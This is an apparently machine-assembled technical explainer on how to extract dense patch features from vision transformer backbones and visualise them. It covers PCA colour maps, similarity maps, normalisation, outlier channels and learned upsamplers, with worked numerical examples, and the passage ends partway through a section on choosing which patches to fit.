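# Visualising the dense features of vision backbones: PCA maps, similarity maps, clustering and saliency

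## Dense features and the reasons for looking at them

A vision backbone is a pretrained image network that engineers reuse as a feature extractor. They usually keep it frozen, leaving its weights unchanged and training only a small model on top. For each image, a typical backbone returns one vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) that summarises the whole image, and another vector for each location on a grid. The grid vectors are the dense features. Engineers use them for tasks that depend on where things are in the image, such as depth estimation and segmentation, which marks the pixels that belong to each kind of object.

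A grid of 256 locations with 768 numbers each is hard to interpret by reading the numbers, so researchers turn it back into an image. They can use principal component analysis (PCA) to give similar vectors similar colours, shade each location by its similarity to a chosen one, group the locations into clusters, or highlight the locations where the model's attention or gradients are strongest. These pictures need no labels, but they are easy to over-interpret, because a pleasing map can result as much from the network's design or the plot settings as from what the network has learned about scenes.

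One practical reason to look at dense features is that a single score can hide damage to them. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a backbone with about 7 billion parameters. Its accuracy at classifying whole images rose throughout training, but its segmentation score began to fall after about 200,000 steps and ended below its early level. Similarity maps showed what had gone wrong. At 200,000 steps, the patches (small squares of the image) that resembled a chosen patch formed a smooth, compact region; by 600,000 steps, unrelated patches elsewhere matched it as well. The team then added a training term, Gram anchoring, that keeps the similarities between patches close to those of an earlier checkpoint, and the dense features recovered.

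In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) started from a similar puzzle. The DINOv2 backbone did well on depth and segmentation but poorly with LOST, an algorithm that finds objects without labels. Attention maps then revealed isolated patches with extreme values. For methods of this sort, maps of the feature vectors are also close to a preview of the result, because a method such as clustering works directly on distances between the vectors, with no trained layer in between.

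### From an image to a grid of tokens

Most of these maps come from vision transformers (ViTs), introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). A ViT cuts an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² square patches of side P. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) uses patches 14 pixels wide, so a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 16 rows and 16 columns, or 256 patches. Each of these patches holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 pixel values, and one learned matrix, the same for all patches, maps them to a vector called the patch token. The token has 384 entries in the Small version of the architecture, 768 in Base, 1,024 in Large and 4,096 in the largest DINOv3 model, and it keeps that length through every layer.

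Smaller patches give a finer grid but slow the model down. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), which introduced DINO, lists 197 tokens for a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches and 785 with 8-pixel patches. Its Small model processes 1,007 images a second with the larger patches and 180 with the smaller ones. DINOv3 also uses 16-pixel patches but trains mainly on 256-pixel images, which gives a 16 × 16 grid.

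The count of 197 includes one extra vector, the [CLS] token (for "class"), which the model places in front of the patch tokens. It has no location and serves as the summary of the whole image. Many recent models also add register tokens, commonly four, for internal computation that large models otherwise carry out in some of the patch tokens. The network discards the registers at its output. With one [CLS] token and four registers, the example image becomes 261 vectors, of which only the 256 patch tokens belong on a map.

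The model still has no record of where each patch came from. Dosovitskiy and colleagues supplied one by adding a different learned vector for each grid position to the patch tokens before the first layer. These position embeddings contain no information about the two-dimensional layout at the start of training, so the model has to learn it. For images larger than those in training, the usual approach is to interpolate the embeddings. DINO and DINOv2 both work this way.

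### What attention does to a patch token

A Base model has 12 layers and a Large model has 24. Each layer first lets tokens exchange information through attention, then passes each token separately through a small two-layer network, the MLP.

For attention, three learned matrices turn each token into a query q, a key k and a value v. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key sets how much of token j's value flows to token i. With d for the length of the keys,

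aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)  and  oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ.

The exponentials and the division, together called a softmax, make the weights aᵢⱼ positive and make them sum to one for each i. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) gives the same rule for all tokens at once as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. For the example image, the weights form a 261 × 261 table, and the best-known attention maps are made from its [CLS] row. A Base model computes 12 such tables in every layer, one for each attention head, and each head has its own queries, keys and values.

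The layer adds the result to the token and does not overwrite it. This is the residual connection. Before each of the two steps a layer normalisation (LN) shifts and rescales the token so that its entries have mean zero and unit variance, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each channel. For a token t, one layer therefore computes

t′ = t + Attention(LN(t)),  t″ = t′ + MLP(LN(t′)).

A patch token is a running sum, so a signal added at the input, such as the position embedding, can persist to the last layer. The sum itself bypasses the normalisation, so tokens can also grow to very different lengths. Both effects matter when drawing maps.

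Rotary position embedding, which DINOv3 uses in a modified form, encodes position in the attention computation instead. *Translution* (2025) traces the method to RoFormer, a language model. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. If Rₘ is the rotation for position m, then (Rₘq)·(Rₙk) = q·(Rₙ₋ₘk), so the attention score depends on the two tokens' positions only through the offset between them. The rotation also leaves the vector's length unchanged, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes. DINOv3 gives each patch coordinates in a box from −1 to 1. During training, the team randomly rescaled the box by a factor between 0.5 and 2 to make the model robust to changes in resolution.

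Convolutional networks, the older design, also produce dense features. They slide small filters over the image and shrink the map as they go. *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* (2021), by Amir and colleagues, compares the ViT with a ResNet, a standard convolutional network whose deepest map is 32 times smaller than the image on each side. A ResNet would reduce the example photograph to 7 × 7 vectors, whereas the ViT keeps its 16 × 16 grid from the first layer to the last. However, the ViT's vectors are less closely tied to their positions in the image. Convolution builds locality into every layer, but in a ViT every token can draw on every other from the first layer onwards. "The feature of this patch" is therefore shorthand for the vector in that patch's slot, which may contain information from anywhere in the image.

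### Training families and how to score them

Four families of training supply most of the backbones whose maps researchers compare.

- Label-supervised models learn to predict the category that a human or a database has assigned to each image.
- Text-supervised models learn to match images with their captions; CLIP, the subject of *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), did so on 400 million pairs.
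- Self-distilled models, the DINO series, train a student network to reproduce the output of a teacher that sees different crops of the same image, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's own.
- Masked autoencoders (MAE), which He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, proposed, hide about 75% of the patches and reconstruct the missing pixels.

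These recipes train the patch tokens in very different ways. In the original ViT and DINO, the training loss applies only to the [CLS] token, and CLIP aligns whole images with whole captions, so patch tokens learn whatever helps represent the whole image. DINOv2 adds a patch-level loss that trains the student to match the teacher's output at patches masked in the student's input. DINOv3 keeps that loss and adds Gram anchoring. MAE's loss is computed entirely on pixels.

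To compare dense features with numbers, researchers train a linear probe, a linear classifier or regressor on top of the frozen vectors. For segmentation, the probe predicts a class for every patch token, and the evaluator enlarges the coarse grid of predictions to the size of the image. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For one class, take the area where prediction and truth agree and divide it by the area that either of them covers. If a dog fills 40 squares, the prediction marks 50, and 30 of these are right, the score is 30/(40 + 50 − 30) = 0.5. Averaging over classes gives mIoU. Oquab and colleagues report these percentages for linear probes on three benchmarks:

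| Backbone | Training | ADE20K (varied scenes) | Cityscapes (streets) | Pascal VOC (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, Giant | text | 39.3 | 60.3 | 71.4 |
| MAE, Huge | masked pixels | 33.3 | 58.4 | 67.6 |
| DINO, Base | self-distilled | 31.8 | 56.9 | 66.4 |
| DINOv2, Giant | self-distilled | 49.0 | 71.3 | 83.0 |

OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP. Siméoni and colleagues measured 49.5 on ADE20K for DINOv2 and 55.9 for DINOv3 in a later test of their own. Gram anchoring accounts for a good part of that lead, because it raised their model from 50.3 to 55.7 during development. The table ranks released models and is a poor guide to training methods, because the DINO model has 85 million parameters and the DINOv2 model has 1.1 billion, and their training images also differ.

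A low probe score does not prove that the information is missing from the features. When Oquab and colleagues replaced the linear layer with a larger decoder on the same frozen backbone, OpenCLIP's depth error on indoor scenes fell from 0.541 to 0.414, and MAE's from 0.517 to 0.415. Some of the gain may come from the decoder reading several layers of the backbone, but the linear layer had clearly missed usable information.

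### How the maps became common

Judging a backbone by its maps became common in 2021, when Caron and colleagues plotted the attention of DINO's [CLS] token and found that it outlined objects, although the model had never trained on masks. *Teaching Matters* (2022) later measured the overlap between attention and objects for several model families and found that MAE and other label-free models could match DINO. Meanwhile, *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* had used PCA to colour the patch vectors at each layer instead of plotting attention. The DINOv2 paper (2023) popularised PCA maps with an opening figure in which corresponding parts of related objects share a colour despite changes of pose and style. Other fields also adopted the technique. *DINOv2 Rocks Geological Image Analysis* (2024), for example, applies it to CT scans of rock, before and after fine-tuning, to see whether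 the features form clear regions as they do in photographs. In 2025, the DINOv3 paper presented PCA and similarity maps of images thousands of pixels wide as evidence of quality, alongside its benchmark tables.

### Three meanings of "what the model has learned"

The claim that a model "has learned" something can mean that the information is present in the features, that it dominates their variance, or that the model's output depends on it. One of these can easily be true when another is false. Position in the image is a convenient example because *What DINO Saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) examined it closely.

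To test whether the features encode position, the team ran a small DINOv2 model on 100 microscope images of materials with no preferred direction, so that cues such as sky or a horizon could not reveal a patch's position. They fitted linear probes on about 2.5% of the patches to predict how far left, how high or how near the centre a patch lay, and tested them on held-out patches. The probes reached an R², the share of variation that the predictions account for, of 0.8 or above. Some individual channels formed a smooth ramp across the image regardless of its content. DINOv3 also had this positional bias, despite its rotary encoding, as did a masked autoencoder, while label-supervised models and CLIP had much less of it.

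None of this shows whether position dominates the features, because a probe can multiply a faint signal by a large weight. If one channel out of 384 records each patch's column exactly but carries a thousandth of the total variance, a linear probe recovers the column perfectly, but a PCA map of the three strongest components may show no trace of it. Dominance can also change with depth. In the PCA maps of Amir and colleagues, the colours mostly follow location in shallow DINO layers and separate a dog from its background in deep ones. Pawlowsky and colleagues cite a related finding that positional information sits in "low-energy" directions of the features, and that these directions lose importance in later layers.

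Testing whether a network depends on positional information requires an intervention. Pawlowsky and colleagues replaced the learned position embeddings with ALiBi, a penalty on attention that grows with the distance between patches. They then fine-tuned the network to reproduce the original features with the four most positional channels set to zero. The new features contained much less positional information, but linear segmentation scores largely held and in some cases rose, so the segmentation probe needed little of the information removed. When the team tried to make the original network's learned embeddings more uniform without this retraining, the output features either degraded or still showed edge effects. This suggests that the original network's computation relies on those embeddings, so a claim about dependence has to specify both the model and the output.

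PCA maps mainly show what dominates the features. Similarity maps and clusters do too, because the largest components of the vectors count most in them. Attention and gradient maps are meant to show what the model's output depends on, but how well they do this is disputed.

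## Extracting a feature map: layer, token type, normalisation and resolution

All of these visualisations start from a grid of vectors. To extract it from the network, a researcher chooses a layer, a type of vector within that layer, a normalisation and an input size. Any of these choices can make two maps of the same image from the same backbone differ.

### From the network's output to a grid

For the 224-pixel example photograph, a Base model with four registers returns 261 vectors of 768 numbers each. In the released DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, the [CLS] token comes first, followed by the registers and then the patch tokens, which run row by row from the top left. Deleting the first five vectors leaves a 256 × 768 table, which can be reshaped to 16 × 16 × 768.

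Mistakes at this stage produce recognisable patterns. If the code deletes only the [CLS] token and keeps the next 256 vectors, the four registers appear in the top left corner and every patch shifts four places to the right, with the end of each row wrapping on to the next. If the code swaps the number of rows and columns for a non-square image, the picture turns into slanted stripes.

Resizing causes a subtler misalignment. The sides of the image must be multiples of the patch size, so preprocessing crops or stretches it, and the resulting map doesn't line up exactly with the original file. For example, Siméoni and colleagues enlarge video frames of 854 × 480 pixels to 1712 × 960 for a model with 16-pixel patches, which makes them slightly too wide, and to 1708 × 966 for one with 14-pixel patches, which makes them slightly too tall.

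### The layer

Most published maps use the last layer. To test this choice, Siméoni and colleagues ran the same tasks on the output of each layer of the 40-layer DINOv3 model. Classification and segmentation scores rose smoothly through the network. Scores for depth estimation, tracking objects through video and matching points between views of a 3D object peaked around layer 32, so tasks that depend on geometry can gain from an earlier layer. The gain was small, however, and the team considers the last layer a good default.

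The original DINO, a much smaller model, showed a clearer difference. Amir and colleagues tested it on 360 pairs of photographs from SPair-71k, a benchmark with hand-marked points on objects of the same category. For each marked point, they found the most similar vector in the other photograph and counted the match as correct if its distance from the correct point was no more than a tenth of the image's longer side. Using the key vectors, they got 52.3% right at layer 9 and 47.1% at layer 11, the last layer (counting from zero). They attribute the difference to information about position that the middle layers still carry. All points on an animal's tail have much the same meaning, so a matching method also needs position to tell the tip from the base.

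Layer 9 of DINO and layer 32 of DINOv3 are both about four fifths of the way through their networks. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, and the DINO comparison covers only two depths.

The positional information that helps with matching can make a map misleading. This is harder to notice in a middle layer than in a shallow one, because a region around a chosen patch may look compact partly due to the patches being near each other.

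### Keys, queries, values or outputs

Within a layer, the features can also come from different facets: the query, the key, the value or the layer's output. *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* compares all four on DINO, using the matching test above and a co-segmentation test, which involves finding the objects that a set of images has in common. For co-segmentation, the method clusters the vectors of all the images together and keeps the clusters that get the most attention from the [CLS] token. The score is the overlap between the segmented region and the true object, computed like the IoU of a single class.

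| Facet | Co-segmentation (%) | Matching, layer 9 (%) | Matching, layer 11 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 79.5 | 52.3 | 47.1 |
| Query | 72.7 | 49.4 | 42.6 |
| Layer output | 69.2 | 50.1 | 46.1 |
| Value | 49.2 | 44.0 | 41.6 |

Keys score highest in every column, although they lead the layer output in matching by only one or two points. Amir and colleagues also found that similarity maps made from keys responded less to background clutter. However, keys and queries carried more positional bias in the middle layers than values and outputs did.

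It helps to know what a key contains. A layer computes its keys from the tokens that enter it, so with xᵢ for the normalised token of patch i on entry, and leaving aside any constant offset,

kᵢ = W xᵢ  and  kᵢ·kⱼ = xᵢᵀ(WᵀW)xⱼ.

The similarity between two keys is therefore a similarity between the previous layer's outputs, with the learned matrix W strengthening some directions and weakening others. The last layer's attention and MLP do not affect its keys, so switching from "last-layer output" to "last-layer keys" changes the depth as well as the facet.

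The advantage of keys does not carry over reliably to newer backbones. Siméoni and colleagues note that DINO's last-layer keys originally gave the best results in object discovery, which means drawing a box around an object without any labels, but that this choice "does not consistently generalize to other backbones". When they used the output vectors for every model instead, DINOv3 beat both DINO and DINOv2. For a recent backbone, the output is the safer starting point, and a caption should name the facet if it is anything else.

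### Outlier dimensions and the final layer norm

While training their 7-billion-parameter models, Siméoni and colleagues noticed that a few feature channels took on extremely large values. These outlier dimensions are large in every patch of every image, unlike high-norm tokens, which are individual patches with unusually long feature vectors. They appeared even though the model had registers. Their values grow from layer to layer, peak at the output, and also increase during training.

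Penalising the large values in these channels during training made the model worse, so the network does use the channels while it learns. Removing them from the trained model barely changed its performance, which suggests that they carry almost no information about the image.

A single channel with very large values can spoil a similarity map. Suppose two patches have 768 channels, where one channel has the value 100 in both patches and the other 767 have values of about 1 or −1 that are unrelated between the two. The dot product is about 100² = 10,000 and the squared length of each vector is about 10,000 + 767, so the cosine similarity is about 10,000/10,767, or 0.93, even though 767 of the channels are unrelated. A map of such features shows high similarity almost everywhere.

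PCA is less vulnerable because it first subtracts each channel's mean, which reduces a constant channel to zero. But large channels are rarely constant. If this one has a standard deviation of 5 across patches while the others have a standard deviation of 1, its variance is 25 times theirs, and it can dominate the first component by itself.

The cure that comes with the model is the final layer norm, which the network applies after its last layer. It has the same form as the normalisation inside each layer, which for channel c of a token t is

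LN(t)_c = γ_c (t_c − μ)/σ + β_c,

where μ and σ are the token's own mean and standard deviation, and γ_c and β_c are the learned scale and offset. Dividing by σ does not help by itself. In the example σ is about 3.7, which shrinks the value of 100 and the values of 1 by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. The work is done by γ_c, and in DINOv3 training had made it small for the outlier dimensions. Siméoni and colleagues therefore recommend applying the final layer norm to last-layer features. Code that reads the vectors straight from the last layer, before this norm, returns them with the outliers intact.

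Earlier layers need more care because they also have outlier dimensions, but the final norm's γ was learned for the last layer. The team saw some tasks get worse when they applied this norm to earlier layers. They suggest standard feature scaling instead, such as PCA or batch normalisation. Batch normalisation subtracts each channel's mean across many patches and images and divides by its standard deviation, which puts the outlier channels on the same scale as the rest. However, it also gives a nearly constant channel as much weight as one that varies strongly with the scene, so a map drawn afterwards no longer shows which channels dominated the original features.

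Normalisation varies more in practice than the advice suggests. In their segmentation system, the DINOv3 team applied the final norm to layers 10, 20, 30 and 40, then added a learned batch normalisation. In their 3D matching test, they ran every backbone with and without the final norm, because some did badly with it, and reported the better result. With an unfamiliar model, it helps to print the average magnitude of each channel before drawing a map. If a handful of channels are many times larger than the rest, the map needs some form of scaling.

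### Grid size

For two common input sizes and patch sizes, the grids come out as follows:

| Input | 14-pixel patches | 16-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 16 × 16 = 256 | 14 × 14 = 196 |
| 448 × 448 | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 28 × 28 = 784 |

Doubling the side of the image quadruples the number of patches and makes the attention tables roughly sixteen times as large.

The table also shows why comparing backbones at the same input size can mislead. The model with 14-pixel patches gets about 30% more cells, and the finer grid alone makes its map look sharper. Siméoni and colleagues equalise the grids instead. In their PCA comparison, models with 16-pixel patches received images of 1280 × 960 pixels and models with 14-pixel patches received 1120 × 840, so every map had 80 × 60 cells. However, the models then no longer receive the same number of pixels.

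### Enlarging the map and enlarging the input

A map of 16 × 16 cells is tiny on a screen, so plotting software enlarges it, often with bilinear interpolation, which makes each new pixel a weighted average of the four nearest cells. Suppose two neighbouring cells hold the values 0 and 1. Their centres are 14 pixels apart, so the enlarged map shows a smooth 14-pixel ramp, wherever the object's edge lies between them and however sharp it is. The result looks more like a photograph but contains no more information than the original 256 vectors. Drawing each cell as a square is uglier but makes the true resolution obvious.

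New detail has to come from new computation on the image. The simplest way is to give the backbone a larger version of the image, so that each patch covers a smaller part of the scene. This takes more computation, and *AnyUp* (2025) warns that it can push the features outside the range the model learned to produce. DINOv3 avoids much of that problem because, after the main run, the team trained it for another 10,000 steps on crops of 512 and 768 pixels. Its segmentation and tracking scores then improved with image size, and its maps looked stable at more than 4,000 pixels a side. A model without such training may well behave differently.

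Larger inputs can help even when the final map is small. For Gram anchoring, Siméoni and colleagues fed images to the earlier checkpoint at twice the normal size, then shrank its feature maps back to the normal grid. The resulting similarities were smoother and more coherent. This step contributed about two of the roughly five points that Gram anchoring added to the segmentation score on ADE20K.

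Another option is to keep the image size and let the patches overlap. With patches of side P placed every S pixels, an image of side H gives (H − P)/S + 1 patches per side. Placing 14-pixel patches every 7 pixels turns the 16 × 16 grid into 31 × 31. Amir and colleagues did this with DINO without retraining, interpolating the position embeddings to fit, and found that it worked well in all their experiments. *AnyUp* gives the same two reservations about this method as about larger images.

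### What learned upsamplers add

Since 2024, researchers have also trained separate networks, called feature upsamplers, to turn the coarse grid into a map with one vector per pixel. FeatUp started this line of work and has two versions (*Upsample Anything*, 2025). One is a general upsampler based on joint bilateral filtering, which averages neighbouring feature vectors and gives more weight to those where the image looks similar. The other fits a small network to each image, which takes more than a minute per image (Mizrahi, Zaretzky and colleagues, *ElasticDino*, 2026). Both are trained so that the fine map agrees with the coarse maps the backbone gives for transformed copies of the image (*RaysUp*, 2026).

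Most successors use attention. In JAFAR, AnyUp and NAF, each output pixel p gets a query computed from the photograph, and the query determines how to mix the backbone's patch vectors fⱼ:

f̂ₚ = Σⱼ aₚⱼ fⱼ, with weights aₚⱼ that are positive and sum to one.

The weights can change abruptly at an edge in the photograph, so the map gets crisp outlines that interpolation cannot produce. But every output vector is still an average of existing patch vectors. If a lamp post is too thin for any patch vector to represent it separately from its background, no choice of weights will produce a vector for the post alone.

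Horikawa, Toida and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorUp*, measured how much these networks gain over plain interpolation. They trained several upsamplers, ran them on seven Base-size backbones and fitted a linear segmentation probe to the result. These are the average mIoU scores in percent:

| Upsampler | Pascal VOC | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear interpolation | 77.9 | 56.8 |
| FeatUp | 77.3 | 56.1 |
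| JAFAR | 80.5 | 56.6 |
| AnyUp | 80.7 | 56.8 |
| NAF | 81.1 | 60.6 |
| AnchorUp | 81.1 | 60.8 |

On street scenes, three of the five learned methods do no better than bilinear interpolation. Horikawa and colleagues attribute this to feature maps being smooth over most of their area, where interpolation is already nearly right. Their own method keeps the interpolated map and learns only a correction, which is concentrated on edges and fine detail. They have a stake in the comparison because it includes their own method, but the older methods' low scores agree with earlier benchmarks that they cite.

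The gain also varies widely between backbones, which the averages don't show. On Pascal VOC, NAF adds 0.8 points to DINOv3 and 6.0 to the core Perception Encoder, a model trained on images and text. Part of the larger gain may come from averaging out noise between neighbouring patches rather than from better outlines.

### What learned upsamplers invent

The extra detail comes from the photograph, which contains many edges that do not separate objects, such as the stripes on a shirt. *PixelUp* (2026) compares PCA maps from several upsamplers on the same DINOv3 backbone, using one set of components for all of them so that the colours are comparable. In these maps, the older methods reproduce the image's texture inside objects, and their features leak from one object into the next at boundaries. FeatUp's general version also enlarges the map in four successive steps, and *UPLiFT* (2026) cites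 evidence that this can make the features drift from their original meaning.

Training can also bring in outside knowledge. LoftUp learns partly from targets built with masks from SAM, a segmentation model. ElasticDino learns by predicting depth, surface normals and object classes, among other things, although it can only move existing feature vectors around, not change them. A clean outline from either method may come from SAM or the training labels, so it is poor evidence that the backbone located the object.

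Upsamplers can also preserve artefacts in the backbone's features. LiFT, JAFAR and UPLiFT learn to reproduce the backbone's features for a larger image, and Mizrahi and colleagues object that this makes any artefacts in those features part of the target. They checked for them in nearly uniform areas of photographs, where the features should be flat. The channels' edges there correlated more strongly with each other (0.29 for DINOv2) than with the image (0.11), as one would expect if the network were adding a pattern shared across channels.

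Sharper maps do not reliably help in 3D either. Xiao, Xiu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Probing of Feature Upsamplers in 2D-to-3D Scene Reconstruction*, used upsampled features to reconstruct 30 scenes and scored how well each reconstruction predicted new camera views. With DINO features, bicubic interpolation (a smoother relative of bilinear) scored 24.15 decibels, where higher is better, and the three learned upsamplers scored between 23.61 and 24.04. These differences are small, and with CLIP features the highest score came from padding the small map with zeros instead of upsampling it. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of spatial detail. The version of the test in which features supplied only the scene's geometry is more informative, because padding failed badly in it. Bicubic interpolation again did best for DINO in that version, but FeatUp did best for CLIP.

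*Another BRIXEL in the Wall* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) introduces BRIXEL, a method that aims to reproduce the feature map of a larger input with less computation. A frozen backbone processes an image at 1,024 pixels and returns a 64 × 64 grid of vectors. It also processes the image at 256 pixels, and a small added network, which also receives the pixels, learns to turn the resulting 16 × 16 grid into the 64 × 64 one. Matching the vectors alone left the boundaries blurry, so the training also compares edges and fine-scale variation.

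With 256-pixel images, this raised the Base DINOv3 model's segmentation score from 46.7 to 49.2 mIoU on ADE20K and from 61.1 to 64.4 on Cityscapes. SigLIP 2 and the spatial version of Perception Encoder, both trained with the help of text, gained about six points on Cityscapes.

Larger input images helped more than BRIXEL's finer feature grid. When Lappe and Giese gave the plain Base model 512-pixel images, it scored 51.4 on ADE20K and 70.0 on Cityscapes, even though its 32 × 32 grid was coarser than BRIXEL's. Yet some of BRIXEL's PCA maps from 256-pixel images looked almost the same as the backbone's own maps from 1,024-pixel images, so the three colour channels did not reveal the information lost by using the smaller input.

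## Projecting patch features to colour with PCA

A pixel has three colour values (red, green and blue), but a patch vector from a Base model has 768 values. PCA finds the three directions in feature space along which the patches differ most, and the map colours each patch by its position along them. The calculation is standard and takes well under a second for one small image. Published maps differ mostly in which patches go into the fit, whether the background is included, and how the projections are converted to colours.

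### The calculation

Put the N patch vectors into a matrix X with one row per patch and d columns, one per channel. Subtract the average patch vector μ from every row to get the centred matrix X̃, then factorise it by singular value decomposition:

X̃ = U S Vᵀ.

The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are the principal components, which are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in feature space. S holds the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, which measure how widely the patches spread along each component. The spread along v₁ is the largest in any direction, the spread along v₂ is the largest in any direction perpendicular to v₁, and so on.

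The score of patch i on component k is its position along that direction:

zᵢₖ = (xᵢ − μ)·vₖ.

The map uses the scores for k = 1, 2 and 3. Because they can be negative or large, the plotting code stretches each component to the range from 0 to 1:

cᵢₖ = (zᵢₖ − minⱼ zⱼₖ) / (maxⱼ zⱼₖ − minⱼ zⱼₖ).

The three values set the patch's red, green and blue. For the 224-pixel example photograph, X has 256 rows and 768 columns, and the result is a colour image of 16 × 16 cells.

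The explained variance of component k is its share of the total squared spread,

rₖ = sₖ² / Σⱼ sⱼ²,

and r₁ + r₂ + r₃ is the share that all three colour channels carry together. Whatever lies outside these components is absent from the map.

PCA receives only the feature vectors, not the patches' positions in the image. Shuffling the rows of X would leave every patch's colour unchanged, except that a component's sign might flip. Smooth regions on the 16 × 16 map therefore come from the features, although bilinear enlargement can add further smoothness.

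### Six patches in colour

Suppose an image has six patches with three feature channels each, and the centred feature vectors are (±3, 0, 0), (0, ±2, 0) and (0, 0, ±1). The principal components are then the three axes. The squared values sum to 18 on the first axis, 8 on the second and 2 on the third, or 28 in all, so the components account for 18/28 = 64.3%, 8/28 = 28.6% and 2/28 = 7.1% of the variance.

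The table compares the colours produced by scaling each channel separately, as in the formula above, with those produced by dividing all three channels by the same number, here the widest channel's range, which is 6.

| Centred vector | Channels scaled separately (R, G, B) | Appearance | One scale for all channels (R, G, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | light red | (1, 0.5, 0.5) |
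| (−3, 0, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | teal | (0, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (0, 2, 0) | (0.5, 1, 0.5) | light green | (0.5, 0.83, 0.5) |
| (0, −2, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | purple | (0.5, 0.17, 0.5) |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | light blue | (0.5, 0.5, 0.67) |
| (0, 0, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | olive | (0.5, 0.5, 0.33) |

The light red and teal patches are 6 units apart in feature space, and the light blue and olive ones are only 2 units apart. Separate scaling makes each pair span the full range of one channel, so colour contrast does not measure variance. A third component with 0.1% of the variance would span the same range of blue as one with 20%, and even an almost uniform wall can produce a vivid map because scaling stretches its small variations to the full range.

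A common scale for the three channels keeps their proportions. In the last column, the two patches on the third axis become greys with a slight tint, which represents their small difference more accurately. However, weak components then nearly disappear, and a reader may need them to see the parts of an object. A simple compromise is to scale the channels separately and print the three percentages in the caption.

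The same six patches show why centring matters. Adding 10 to the third channel of every vector gives the patches a large average but leaves the differences between them unchanged. Without centring, the sums of squares become 18, 8 and 602. The leading direction is now the third axis, which in effect represents the average patch. Its apparent share is 96%, although the patches differ least along it.

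### Removing the background first

In a photograph of a dog on grass, the largest difference between patches is often the one between dog and grass. One colour channel then separates the two, and the dog's head, body and legs have to share what is left. The DINOv2 paper popularised a two-stage procedure that deals with this by running PCA twice. Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, write it out in formulas:

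1. Take several images of the same class, extract their patch vectors without the [CLS] tokens, and stack them in one matrix.
2. Fit a PCA and compute every patch's score on the first component.
3. Keep the patches whose score reaches a threshold λ, and treat the rest as background. Yu and colleagues set λ to 1/2.
4. Fit a second PCA to the remaining patches of all the images together, and use its first three components for red, green and blue.

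The difference between object and background no longer affects the second fit, so its components describe differences within the objects. Because one fit covers all the images, a part such as a leg tends to get the same colour in each.

Yu and colleagues used these maps to compare a standard ViT with CRATE, a transformer whose layers they derive from an explicit optimisation problem. Both models were trained only on labelled images. The colours in the CRATE maps follow object parts; for instance, a horse's legs stand out in the red channel. The ViT maps have much less structure.

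The two sets of features are not fully comparable, though, because the ViT's are keys, whereas CRATE uses a single projection in place of separate queries, keys and values. The team also gives the same threshold of 1/2 for both, although the two architectures may not produce features of the same magnitude. Masks made from the Small models' attention maps also support the ranking, scoring 23.9% mIoU on Pascal VOC for CRATE and 14.1% for the ViT. A ViT trained with DINO scored 27.0%.

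The same paper includes maps that need no threshold. They show the first component separately in grey and map components 2, 3 and 4 to the three colour channels. This discards no patches, so it cannot remove part of the object by mistake. But PCA is still fitted to the background as well, so variation there can take up some of the colours.

### When the threshold keeps the wrong patches

The threshold can keep the background and delete the object because the sign of the first component is arbitrary. If v₁ is the first component, −v₁ is equally valid, since it describes the same line in the opposite direction, and software may return either one. Keeping the patches with positive scores can therefore keep the dog in one run and the grass in another. The formulas of Yu and colleagues do not include a step for choosing the sign, so the user has to look at the mask and flip it if necessary. For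 larger batches, the user can assume that the border of a photograph is mostly background and automatically flip the sign whenever most border patches have positive scores, but this fails for close-ups.

Even with the correct sign, thresholding the first component fails if that component doesn't separate the subject from the background. When a face fills the whole frame, the largest difference may be between hair and skin, and the threshold then separates those instead. A street or an aerial photograph has no single subject to keep. The features may also vary most with position in the image, or a few high-norm tokens may dominate the component.

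The size of the object also affects how well a threshold of zero separates it from the background. Centring makes the average score zero, so the position of zero relative to the object's and background's scores depends on how much of the image each region covers. Suppose the object patches and background patches form two groups along the first component, with centres 5 units apart and a standard deviation of 1 within each group. If the object covers 10% of the image, its centre lies at 4.5 and the background's at −0.5, and about 31% of the background patches have positive scores. In an image of 256 patches, a threshold of zero would keep about 26 object patches and 71 background patches, so the second PCA would mostly describe background.

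Raising the threshold to 0.5 reduces the 71 to about 37. But if the object covers 90% of the image, its centre lies at 0.5, and the same threshold removes half of it. A threshold halfway between the object and background centres works in both cases. One way to find it is to plot a histogram of the first-component scores and place the threshold in the gap between the two peaks. If there is no gap, the first component probably does not separate object from background.

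The effect of a fixed threshold also depends on the scale of the features. If a model's features were ten times larger, a threshold of 0.5 would act like one of 0.05 on the original features. Expressing the threshold λ as a fraction of the scores' standard deviation avoids this.

The formulas by Yu and colleagues also omit centring in both fits. Standard PCA software usually centres the data automatically, so their code may too, but anyone who implements the formulas literally could run into the problem with the average patch described above. This is especially likely in the second fit, because the selected patches all have a high first score, so their average is far from zero. Centring the selected patches on their own mean fixes this.

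### Which patches to fit

Since PCA describes the differences within the set of patches it receives, the choice of images partly determines what the colours mean.

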